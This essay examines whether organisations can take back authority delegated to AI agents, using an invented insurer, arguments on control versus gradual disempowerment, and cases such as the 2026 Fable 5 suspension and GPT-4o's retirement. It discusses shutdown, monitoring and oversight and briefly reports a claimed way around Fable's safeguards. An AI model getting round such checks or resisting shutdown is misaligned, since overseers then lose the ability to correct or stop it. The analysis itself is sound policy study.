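# Whether authority delegated to AI can be withdrawn once work depends on it

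## Delegated authority and four ways of withdrawing it

Delegated authority is permission for an automated system to decide or act without a person deciding each case. Banks have long given it to the software that blocks suspicious card payments. Many organisations now give it to AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software. Withdrawal means taking back that permission in any way.

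People disagree about how far it will remain possible to withdraw authority from AI. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, and that people can and should remain in control of it. Others expect organisations to lose the staff, skills and procedures they would need to manage without AI. Much of the evidence comes from older cases in which organisations took work back from contractors, scrapped government software or tried to stop using established medical treatments.

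### What agents do in late 2026

Much of the work agents do is routine. People use Cowork, an office agent that can operate a Mac or Windows desktop directly, mainly for everyday office tasks, according to The Decoder's report on usage data from Anthropic, which makes Cowork and the Claude models. In a KPMG survey for the third quarter of 2026, 69% of companies worldwide and 81% of Chinese companies had deployed agents in their technology or IT functions, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). A separate Chinese survey in the same article found that 13.4% of enterprises count "digital employees" in their formal headcount and set performance indicators for them. Large firms are more likely to be scaling agents. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were doing so, up from 27%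 a year earlier, while the figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

A firm can deploy an agent and delegate very little to it. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 developers and technology professionals by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers. The survey found that workplace use of agents had risen sharply but that most organisations still limited the agents' autonomy. Anthropic is an extreme case among users. By August 2026 its interactive agents were working six times as many hours as its employees, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Yet 80% of the delays in Claude sessions there came from agents waiting for a person, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Those delays give people a reason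 to let agents carry on alone.

### Capability, power and delegation

A system's capability is what it can do when given a task, while its power is what it is both permitted and able to bring about in the world. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They propose intervening at the step from capability to power, for example through the security principle of least privilege, which gives a system only the access its task needs. They make the same point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they say that benefits and risks arise when somebody deploys AI.

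Delegation gives a capable AI system authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that delegating means assigning responsibility and authority as well as dividing up a job. Suppose an insurer with 40 claims handlers lets an AI system read claim files and suggest payments. The system may be very good at this and still have almost no power, because a handler must approve each payment. The insurer then gives the system a login to the payment software and stops requiring a signature for most settlements. The model is the same, but it now settles 90% of claims, and the insurer keeps 6 handlers for the rest.

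Delegation gave the system permission to settle claims and a login to do it with, and withdrawal has to remove both. A memo forbidding the system to settle claims achieves little while the login still works. Withdrawal also affects only later claims and doesn't undo earlier settlements. Tomašev and colleagues sort tasks by reversibility and count a financial trade or an email to an outsider as irreversible. A settlement paid to a claimant is not much easier to reverse.

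The insurer's cut from 40 handlers to 6 is harsher than most firms report. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs, but they did describe reduced hiring, and roles and workplaces reorganised around the software. Earlier in the year, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and nine in ten saw no effect on employment at their firms over the previous three years. The evidence from insurance is mixed. CLARA Analytics now sells what it calls "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex injury claims, according to Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026), but in the same month the outlet reported that State Farm was adding 3,000 claims jobs. A real insurer would more likely reach 6 handlers by not replacing people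 who leave, which takes longer.

### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate must choose one of several projects. The superior studies the projects and has probability E of learning what they are worth; the subordinate has probability e. If she learns their worth, she picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. If she does not, she does best to approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because his favourite is still worth αB to her on average (α, between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests agree) and a blind choice could turn out much worse. Before subtracting the effort she puts into studying the projects, her expected gain is EB + (1 − E)eαB. The subordinate in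 effect decides with probability (1 − E)e. She keeps the right to overrule him, but when she has too much to supervise or too little time, E falls and she seldom has grounds to use it.

The insurer never signs away its right to decide, so it keeps formal authority over every claim from the first month to the fifth year, but it can lose real authority. The model fits software imperfectly, because its subordinate has a career and likes an easy life, whereas most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, according to Tomašev and colleagues. Interests can still diverge, for instance if the designers gave the system a faulty objective. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026), by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, applies the 1997 distinction directly to AI. Park argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even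 where managers still sign off on the final decision.

### The four forms

Delegated authority can be withdrawn in four ways. Replacement transfers the authority to another automated system. Narrowing keeps the system in place but lets it decide fewer things, or requires it to wait for a person's approval again. A return to people gives the task back to staff. Ending the task means nobody does it any longer.

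People arguing about whether authority "can be taken back" go wrong when they confuse these kinds of withdrawal. A firm that changes AI vendor withdraws authority from one system but still delegates it to AI. If the insurer drops its vendor for a competitor in the fifth year, an AI still settles 90% of claims and the same 6 people handle the rest, so the switch is not evidence that people could take over. An equally easy mistake is to conclude that the insurer can't change vendor because it has nobody left who could do the work of the missing 34 handlers. It may still be free to switch next quarter.

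To see what each form would require, suppose that 1,000 claims arrive every week and that a handler needs 96 minutes for an average one. That is exactly full-time work for 40 people at 40 hours a week. (These figures are as invented as the insurer.)

| Form | In the first month | In the fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A second vendor, a link to the payment software, and a trial against decisions the 40 handlers made a few weeks ago | A second vendor and new links to every other program that has come to use the old system's output; the only recent decisions to test against are mostly the old system's own |
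| Narrowing, from 90% of claims to 60% | Ten former handlers, many still working out their notice | Ten recruits with training, and someone who knows which claims the AI should give up |
| Return to people | All 34 former handlers, their desks and a manual that is still correct | At least 34 recruits, people able to teach them, a new manual, and some way of settling claims meanwhile |
| Ending the task | A decision to pay small claims unexamined, or to stop selling the policies and see out the existing ones | Much the same decision, though other departments may by now rely on the claims data |

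Ending the task is the form of withdrawal that changes least over time, because it requires no skill that the insurer might have lost. It is also the least available to an insurer, which owes its existing customers a settlement whether or not it trusts its software. But the insurer can stop examining some claims. If it pays every claim under £200 without review, neither a person nor a machine decides those claims.

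Narrowing looks cheapest, especially if the AI keeps working and a person approves each settlement, because that requires no new staff. But the 6 handlers have 240 hours a week between them, and their own 100 claims take 160 of those even if they are no harder than average. The remaining 80 hours, spread over the AI's 900 settlements, leave a little over five minutes for each, compared with the 96 minutes a handler used to spend. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, E is close to zero, and the insurer has regained the right to approve settlements but very little control over them. Wilmers and colleagues describe a similar shortage of time at Anthropic, where even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about human control in general, but in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay they predict that requiring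 approval of every action will, in most settings, either become a formality or lose out to a less safe competitor. Cutting the AI's share of claims to 60% would cost ten salaries, but people would then decide 400 claims a week themselves.

Unlike narrowing, replacement can free an organisation from the limits a vendor has trained into a system. Park describes "stacked delegation", in which an organisation delegates judgement to a system whose limits an outside vendor has already set in training. The organisation can rewrite its instructions, but this changes the system's recommendations only within those limits. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after the training that instils a vendor's chosen values, and found the later version much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it good reason to. Leading commercial models were about as rigid or more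 so. An insurer that wants its system to give hardship more weight in settlements may therefore find that no instruction works and that it needs another vendor's model, whose limits it will not have chosen either.

### Judging a withdrawal

Any case, real or invented, can be judged by how long the withdrawal took, how much money it cost, how good the work was afterwards, and whether the withdrawal lasted.

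The time a withdrawal takes runs from the decision to withdraw until work is going normally under the new arrangement. The system may be switched off at the start or the end of that period, and the difference is large. Say the insurer needs nine months to recruit and train 34 handlers in the fifth year. If the AI keeps settling claims meanwhile, customers notice nothing. If it has to stop at once, the 6 remaining handlers can settle only 150 of each week's 1,000 claims, and after 39 weeks some 33,000 are waiting. The restored staff of 40 can only keep pace with new claims, and ten extra handlers would need about two and a half years to clear the backlog. AI might also shorten the nine months. In *Can AI turn a three-year claims adjuster into a 20-year veteran?*, Snape (2026) reports that the head of claims at the insurer MSIG USA thinks technology could greatly speed up the development of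 adjusters, though the standard for entry-level recruits is rising too.

Money includes switching costs, meaning everything a firm spends or gives up to move from one way of working to another, and the ongoing cost of the new arrangement. Recruiting and training 34 people is a one-off expense, but employing them at, say, £50,000 each adds £1.7 million every year. A later finance director will look at the annual cost.

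An insurer can compare the quality of work after a withdrawal with the AI's work just before it or with the handlers' work before any delegation. Work returned to people might fall short of the first baseline and match the second. For claims, the natural measures are the number of wrong payments found in an audit and the number of settlements that claimants successfully appeal. Where the withdrawal consists of an approval step, the rate at which staff overrule the system is another measure, but it should be read alongside the audit because a rate near zero could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking.

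Nobody can know on the day a withdrawal is announced whether it will last. If the insurer rehires its handlers in March and gives their claims to a different AI eighteen months later, the return to people was real while it lasted, but the whole period amounts to a slow and expensive replacement.

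## The claim that people can always take authority back, and the reply

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that lasting human control of AI requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They say that calling AI normal is a description, a prediction and a prescription, and that the prediction covers only what they consider the median outcome. Their argument gives reasons to expect that people can usually take authority back, but no guarantee that they always can.

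### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to last

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their argument with the long gap between a technical advance and its effects on society. Researchers invent a method, companies build products on it, people decide to use the products, and organisations eventually change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limits. Since AI helps or harms people only once somebody deploys it, each stage also lets people refuse it, delay it or attach conditions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they call these opportunities "points of leverage".

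Their evidence comes from software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. They compiled about 50 uses of such software and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They attribute much of the lag to safety. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis had looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) quotes these findings to dispute their relevance.

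Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to try AI on minor tasks before trusting it with consequential ones, so that a system prone to misreading instructions fails while little depends on it. Self-driving cars developed in roughly this way over more than two decades. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data and then better software, but safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last.

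Once a system has authority, people can control it in many ways besides alignment (training it to have the right aims). They can audit how well it does its job, both before deployment and periodically afterwards. They can also monitor it at work and step in when it departs from expected behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with defending against phishing, where email filters, browser protections and staff training work best, while restricting what people can write in an email would do little. In the guide they conclude that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

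Many limits on what AI can do also lie outside the AI system, so improving the system's design does not by itself remove them. A doctor who lets a chatbot decide on treatment still faces malpractice liability and a professional code, however capable the chatbot becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, though they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong in that case.

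### What they assert and what they only imply

Narayanan and Kapoor state that people and organisations will mostly hold control, but they at most imply that people could do the work again. Through auditing and monitoring, the insurer from the previous section can find out that its claims system has started to underpay, and can justify narrowing the system's authority or replacing it. The insurer would still need 34 claims handlers to return the work to people.

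In the future that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, controlling AI makes up a growing share of people's work. This makes it harder to assume that people could take the work back. Someone who has spent five years monitoring a claims system may be very good at spotting its errors without ever having settled a difficult claim. As jobs turn more completely into supervision, control increasingly has to mean narrowing the AI's authority, replacing the system or ending the task.

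Their guide separates two arguments that readers can accept independently. The economic argument is that better AI doesn't remove the obstacles to adopting it, and the safety argument is that control is achievable without alignment. Both apply to returning authority to people, because an organisation needs to be able to stop its system and then has to reorganise its work, which is slow according to the economic argument.

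Their more recent writing gives institutions a larger role. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe advanced AI as transformative but expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They call established institutions an important source of stability, but one that needs serious reform. They also want resilience to become central to managing AI risks and regard it as the most neglected defence today. The earlier guide uses "resilience" to mean being able to respond quickly to unforeseen effects instead of trying to predict or prevent them all.

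This comes closer to saying that control has to be maintained. But some of the limits outside the system are also the bottlenecks that delay AI's benefits. Kapoor and colleagues ask, for example, how regulators could make drug testing faster, and what hinders testing by computer simulation. A good reform might remove the delay and keep the protection, but a careless one would remove a limit that the original argument for control relied on.

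### How people could lose influence without a revolt by machines

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose influence over society even if no AI system ever seized power. They say economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has much less reason to educate its citizens and keep their cooperation than one funded by taxes on their work.

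Competition removes the second protection and then weakens the first. A firm that insists on close human oversight will lose ground to rivals that let AI decide faster. Governments might protect people's economic position, but the firms that profit from replacing workers will have more money to spend on influencing them. This can happen without anyone choosing the outcome. Prosperity may also hide it, because Kulveit and colleagues allow for a milder version in which people stay rich but have less and less say. In a simplified model they adapt from earlier economic work, wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete, so good pay would be poor evidence that workers' position was secure.

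Their most useful idea for judging whether authority can be withdrawn is anticipatory disinvestment. If people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they stop training for it and firms stop paying for the training, even before the AI is good enough. The insurer's plan for returning claims handling to people assumed it could find 34 recruits and someone to teach them. If the whole industry has stopped training handlers, recruits become scarce even for an insurer that never automated anything.

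*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar loop inside government. In its scenario, set around 2049, institutions lose the capacity to deliberate, so they delegate more to AI and then lose more capacity. Elections and budgets continue, but AI systems make the decisions that matter. The scenario is not supported by measurements, and it assumes AI far more general than most organisations would need to become dependent on AI.

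A simple model shows how sensible individual choices could produce this. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts an equation that the economist W. Brian Arthur used to explain why societies get stuck with particular technologies. The value to each user of relying on AI is P(n)/C + rn, where n is the number of users, P(n) is the quality of the results, C is the effort needed to get them, and r is the benefit each additional user brings to the others, for instance because their work fits together more easily. Quality falls as n rises, because errors spread undetected and people become worse at checking. But the value to each user keeps rising as long as r is larger than the drop in P(n)/C caused by each new user. Everyone can therefore have good reason to start relying on AI even as the results get worse.

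The model makes leaving AI look unattractive even when r is zero. Suppose people working by hand get 95% of cases right for two units of effort, and AI takes one unit. Manual work is then worth 0.95/2 = 0.475, so users do better to stay with AI until it gets fewer than 47.5% of cases right. This threshold is so low because the equation treats halving the effort as equivalent to doubling the accuracy, which is a weakness. No insurer facing lawsuits over wrong settlements would make that trade. The model fits much better when the work is low-stakes and someone else bears the consequences of errors.

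### Being able to stop a system and being able to do without it

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that switching a system off is often a practical and effective safeguard. It works if people notice the danger in time, can trace it to components within their reach, and can interrupt those components without creating a greater hazard. These conditions also apply in much less dramatic cases. An organisation that has no other way to do its work can fail the last condition even if it keeps every legal right and password needed to switch the system off.

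An organisation has a nominal ability to withdraw authority if it has the right and the technical means to stop the system. It has a practical ability if it can also get the work done another way or tolerate leaving it undone. This differs from Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority, which concerns who effectively makes a decision. The insurer's managers might know which settlements are wrong and intend to overrule them. They would then have real authority over the decision to stop the system, but if they stopped it, they would still have nobody to settle 850 of each week's 1,000 claims.

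Sienicki and Sienicki list six things that determine whether people can intervene effectively:

- whether they can locate the process;
- whether they can observe what it does;
- whether somebody has effective authority to act;
- whether they can isolate the relevant components;
- how much important work depends on the system;
- whether an independent fallback exists.

In its fifth year the insurer does well on the first four. It knows where the system runs, can read its settlements, has managers entitled to stop it, and can isolate it by revoking one login. It does badly on the other two. Sienicki and Sienicki don't quantify any of these or offer a formula for combining them, so the list can show where an organisation is weak but can't rank organisations.

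*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, a 2026 paper, tries to quantify part of the problem with φ, the fraction of a system's decisions that it may put into effect without anyone outside substantially reversing them. The insurer's φ was close to zero when every settlement needed a handler's signature. It rose when the insurer dropped the signature, and a claimant's right to a proper human appeal would lower it somewhat. The paper describes human governance as "increasingly nominal" when an AI subsystem with broad permissions has the most control. But φ measures only permission, so two insurers with the same φ could have very different prospects of managing without AI if only one had kept its handlers.

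Sienicki and Sienicki are more cautious than Kulveit and colleagues about where dependence leads. They argue that delegation alone doesn't amount to disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Independent fallbacks, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions make stopping easier. A long failure to recover wouldn't prove that recovery was impossible, and anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain what removed the alternatives.

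### How each side answers the other

The two sides disagree directly about competition. Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be good business, which would give firms a commercial reason to keep control. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that AI will work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for close oversight to keep up. The commercial argument is a good one where errors are visible and the firm pays for them. An insurer whose claims system makes a costly mistake every month, for example, has a reason to keep its claims handlers. But the commercial incentive does nothing to preserve a fallback when the system works well, because five years of good performance would give the insurer a reason to let the handlers go.

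Narayanan and Kapoor's guide also includes a point that supports their opponents. They write that competition in legal services and scientific research is so strong that productivity gains from AI feed an arms race without producing much value for society. A law firm that gave up AI alone would fall behind, even if every firm would be no worse off if they all gave it up together. Rules that bind all the firms might solve this, and such rules are among the external limits Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments will remain independent enough to impose them.

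The AI Futures Project disputes the claim that institutions slow adoption, arguing that the most aggressive adopters set the pace and that language models have spread outside institutional channels. It cites a study from about 2024 in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decision-making. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites an American Medical Association survey for the same year in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The figures may be compatible, since clinical decision-making covers much more than diagnosis, and both are now old. How doctors got access matters more to whether authority can be withdrawn. A hospital that can cancel its contract for a sepsis tool still has no login to revoke when its doctors consult a chatbot on their own phones.

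Members of the AI Futures Project think control suits an early period, when AI is close to human ability, and might work indefinitely if AI stayed at that level. They expect it to fail against much more capable systems, and compare relying on it to using ordinary internet security against a national intelligence service. Kapoor and colleagues also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a widening gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

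*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios in which people gradually lose influence, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, people might keep a role in enough of the economy to retain their influence. This objection has more force against a forecast about all of humanity than against the possibility of dependence in a single organisation. The AI the insurer already has could replace its handlers, and a pause in progress would not bring them back.

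The rival groups still agree that AI should not control critical systems autonomously, as they wrote in a joint statement in November 2025, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*. Such a rule would prevent the most dangerous kinds of dependence. But someone would still have to decide when a system had become critical, and a payments or scheduling system can become critical gradually as other work comes to depend on it.

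### Whether slow institutions also delay withdrawal

If organisations change slowly, they will probably be slow both to adopt AI and to give it up. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide gives air traffic control as an example of delayed adoption, since it still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous costs of failing to modernise. It is equally an example of an institution that can't get rid of a system it wants to replace.

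AI may also shorten the delay in handing work over relative to the delay in taking it back. According to the guide, companies can now release a new capability to users instantly, whereas buyers of early home computers had years to get used to the idea. Learning to use AI well still takes time, and reorganising a company around it takes longer. But an employee can hand a task to a chatbot right away, without waiting for the company to reorganise, while taking back a whole department's work involves recruitment, training and new procedures.

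Slow adoption does have an advantage, because dependence also builds up slowly. Suppose the insurer loses 34 of its 40 handlers evenly over five years by not replacing people who leave. If it discovers a serious fault at the end of the second year, it still has about 26 handlers, whereas it would have had 6 if it had cut all 34 jobs at the start. Slow decision-making reduces this advantage, because handlers keep leaving. If the insurer takes a year to decide what to do, it will have about 20 left.

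On those figures slowness helps overall, but only because the fault appeared early. After the fifth year no handlers are left, so slow adoption has nothing more to protect and every month of indecision adds to the harm. Replacement and narrowing may be quicker at any stage because they can leave most of the work with software, although a public body may need months of procurement even to change supplier. Institutional delay is therefore weak evidence that people can take authority back, since it mainly gives them longer to act before a return becomes expensive.

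### The questions of fact

Much of the disagreement concerns the future of AI, which no present evidence can settle. Four narrower questions are open to investigation now.

Narayanan and Kapoor place control with people and organisations, but several organisations may share it. A customer can end its own use of a model, and a vendor can end use by all its customers. Neither can necessarily stop copies that others run or undo what other software has already done with the output. The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026 is a recent test of how far a powerful customer's control extends.

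Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in abilities that AI is about to replace. An organisation can let skills lapse and still take the work back if experienced staff recover their old standard after a few weeks of practice, but not if recovery takes years or the next generation never learned the work. Studies of skill decay are more relevant to the first possibility than the second.

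A firm that saved £1.7 million a year by delegating to AI might accept paying that much again to employ people. It is less likely to accept a long backlog as well, or having to charge more than competitors that kept their AI. How hard it is to take authority back also depends on when the firm tries, and nobody has shown that the difficulty rises steadily. It could stay low for years and then jump when the last person who knows the old procedure retires.

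**Do institutions act in time?** Sienicki and Sienicki note that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy all developed ways of managing their hazards, which shows that institutions can adapt but not that they will adapt quickly enough. An institution can improve and still fall further behind. Kapoor and colleagues are counting on reform, but Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressures that make reform necessary to weaken the people who would carry it out. To act in time, the insurer would have to decide while it still employs enough handlers to train new ones.

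## Who can switch an AI system off

The insurer can stop its claims system by revoking one login. Other parties may also be able to stop it, and the insurer can't overrule them. Who they are depends mostly on who holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. A developer may keep the weights on servers it controls and sell access over the internet, install them on a customer's device, or publish them for anyone to download.

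### A model reached over the internet

An insurer that rents a model sends each claim to the provider's servers through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, and gets an answer back. The insurer can end this in minutes by cancelling the key that identifies it as a customer, or an employee can stop sending requests. Neither action affects other customers, but if the provider removes the model from its service, every customer's next request fails.

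Customers may get a developer's model through a cloud company, which sells it from its own data centres and on its own timetable. They can find it hard to tell whose timetable applies. In *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, Patel (2026) asked Microsoft's support forum whether its Azure cloud would follow OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in retiring two models. Patel needed to switch "before my prod goes down" ("prod" is the software that real customers were using). In November 2026 someone on OpenAI's community forum was still asking whether the two companies had different retirement dates for another model.

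Routine retirements come with advance notice. *Deprecation notice*, an email from OpenAI that a customer posted on the same forum, announced a series of API shutdowns over the following three to six months. The company's current schedule gives six months' notice for several models, and OpenAI applies the same date to fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own data. An insurer that had spent a year adapting a model to its old claims would lose the adapted version on the same day as the original. Six months is long enough to test another model, but too short to return the work to people if recruiting and training 34 handlers takes nine months.

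### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required a licence before Anthropic gave any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes this as recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

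Willison (2026) timed the shutdown in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a blog post that reuses Anthropic's title. A script sent Fable the word "hi" about once a minute until 9:59 p.m., when the reply was an error message recommending Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. That was four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

Anthropic's other models kept running. New sessions opened with the customer's default model or Opus 4.8, while open Fable sessions ended with an error, according to the company's announcement in 9to5Mac. Businesses whose software called Fable had to change that software themselves. Most customers therefore got a replacement that someone else had chosen, and it was sometimes worse. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic halts access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes its reviewer's programming project, which stopped because the older models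 were much less accurate at it.

The government could not switch the system off itself. It relied on Anthropic to obey an order whose legal basis was uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out the probable reasoning behind the order in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. US export rules cover "technology" as well as physical goods, and treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without consulting the public. But customers who use a model over an API never receive its weights, so a control on the weights alone would have applied only to Anthropic's foreign staff. It is far from clear whether remote use counts as an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing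 law didn't cover it.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts, in an argument that did not involve Anthropic's customers. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that would let people use the model as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

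The department later let specific partners use the models again, and it lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) put the interruption at less than three weeks, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported on 1 July that access to Fable was back worldwide. In its fifth year, the insurer can settle only 150 of each week's 1,000 claims without AI. If it had depended on Fable and found no substitute, more than 2,000 claims would have been waiting when access returned.

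On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to release the model widely. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, although an executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any such intention. The think tank criticizes the administration but accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and it wants Congress to add disclosure and judicial review. The administration has finished a framework for new models but declined to publish it. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know which models it covers. A business therefore can't find out in advance whether the government expects to control the model it is about to rely on.

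A bill now before Congress would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use it, and defying an emergency order would cost them up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

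### The removal of GPT-4o

OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from its users in August 2025, on the day it launched GPT-5, and it needed no government order to do so. After strong protests from users, it restored the model to paying subscribers within days. The following month, some of those subscribers noticed that a different model answered when a conversation turned emotional, even though they had selected GPT-4o. OpenAI called this a safety measure, but it had in effect limited what GPT-4o could do without telling its users.

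On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now had the warmth users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a history of the campaign by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports protesters' objection that ChatGPT had kept switching people to GPT-5 and that free users couldn't select the old model at all. The objection is fair, because even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show how many people would have chosen GPT-4o if the two models had been equally easy to reach. OpenAI also faced several wrongful death lawsuits that mentioned the model (Small, 2026, *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*), but its announcement did not give them as a reason.

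Many of the protesters relied on GPT-4o for company more than for work. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed nearly 1,500 posts from the week of the first removal. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o model* reports Lai's finding that over 33% of the posts described the chatbot as more than a tool and 22% as a companion. People who post in a protest aren't typical users, but these results help explain why the protesters didn't think a newer model could replace GPT-4o, even though it did the same tasks.

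The second protest failed. By 11 October a petition to keep GPT-4o had 23,930 signatures, and about thirty people had held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters. 量子位 reports that users' demands shrank over the year, from bringing the model back, to publishing its weights, to promising not to delete them. A separate petition for the weights had only 472 signatures. OpenAI has not responded to these requests.

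OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o stayed available through the API, so programmers could keep using it after ordinary subscribers could not. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that other users tried to build their own versions. API access is also ending. OpenAI was due to shut down the earliest version there on 23 October, and a thread on its forum gives 14 January 2027 as the date for GPT-4o.

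A provider can bring back a retired model as long as it keeps the weights. Caswell (2026), in *Where do old AI models go when they die?*, reports that providers almost never delete the models they retire. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. But only the provider decides whether to switch a preserved model back on.

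### A model installed on a device

A phone, a laptop or a hospital scanner can run a small model on its own chip. Unlike a rented model, it keeps working when the internet connection is cut. The user can stop it by turning off the feature or deleting the app. An employer that manages its staff's devices can remove the app remotely, but each device carries out the command only when it next connects.

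The developer can usually change or disable the model through a software update. In January 2025 Apple suspended the AI summaries of news alerts on iPhones after they garbled headlines, including one from the BBC. It did so through an operating system update, so each phone kept showing the summaries until its owner installed the update. If an app regularly checks its licence online, the developer can disable it faster by refusing to renew the licence.

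Automatic updates may also allow someone other than the user to switch a system off. A clinic that relies on a scanner's software could find that the manufacturer has disabled a feature overnight. The clinic can prevent this by keeping the scanner offline, but then it also misses updates that would fix dangerous faults. A government would normally act through the manufacturer, by ordering a change or banning further sales, and any change it ordered would reach scanners no faster than the update did.

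### An open-weight model

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run on their own machines. Khawam writes that a developer loses control of the files once it has published them. Every copy is as good as the original and works without contacting the developer. The developer can delete the download page, but it doesn't know how many copies exist or where they are, and it can't confirm that anyone has deleted one. People also compress the files, retrain them and publish the results under other names.

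In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM-2 and took it down about a day later, explaining that they had forgotten to run a required safety test. By then other people had downloaded the model and posted copies elsewhere.

Licences don't help much either. The group that asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o wanted it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants an irrevocable right to copy. If OpenAI had agreed, it could not have legally withdrawn that permission. GPT-4o's users wanted the weights so that nobody could take the model from them a third time.

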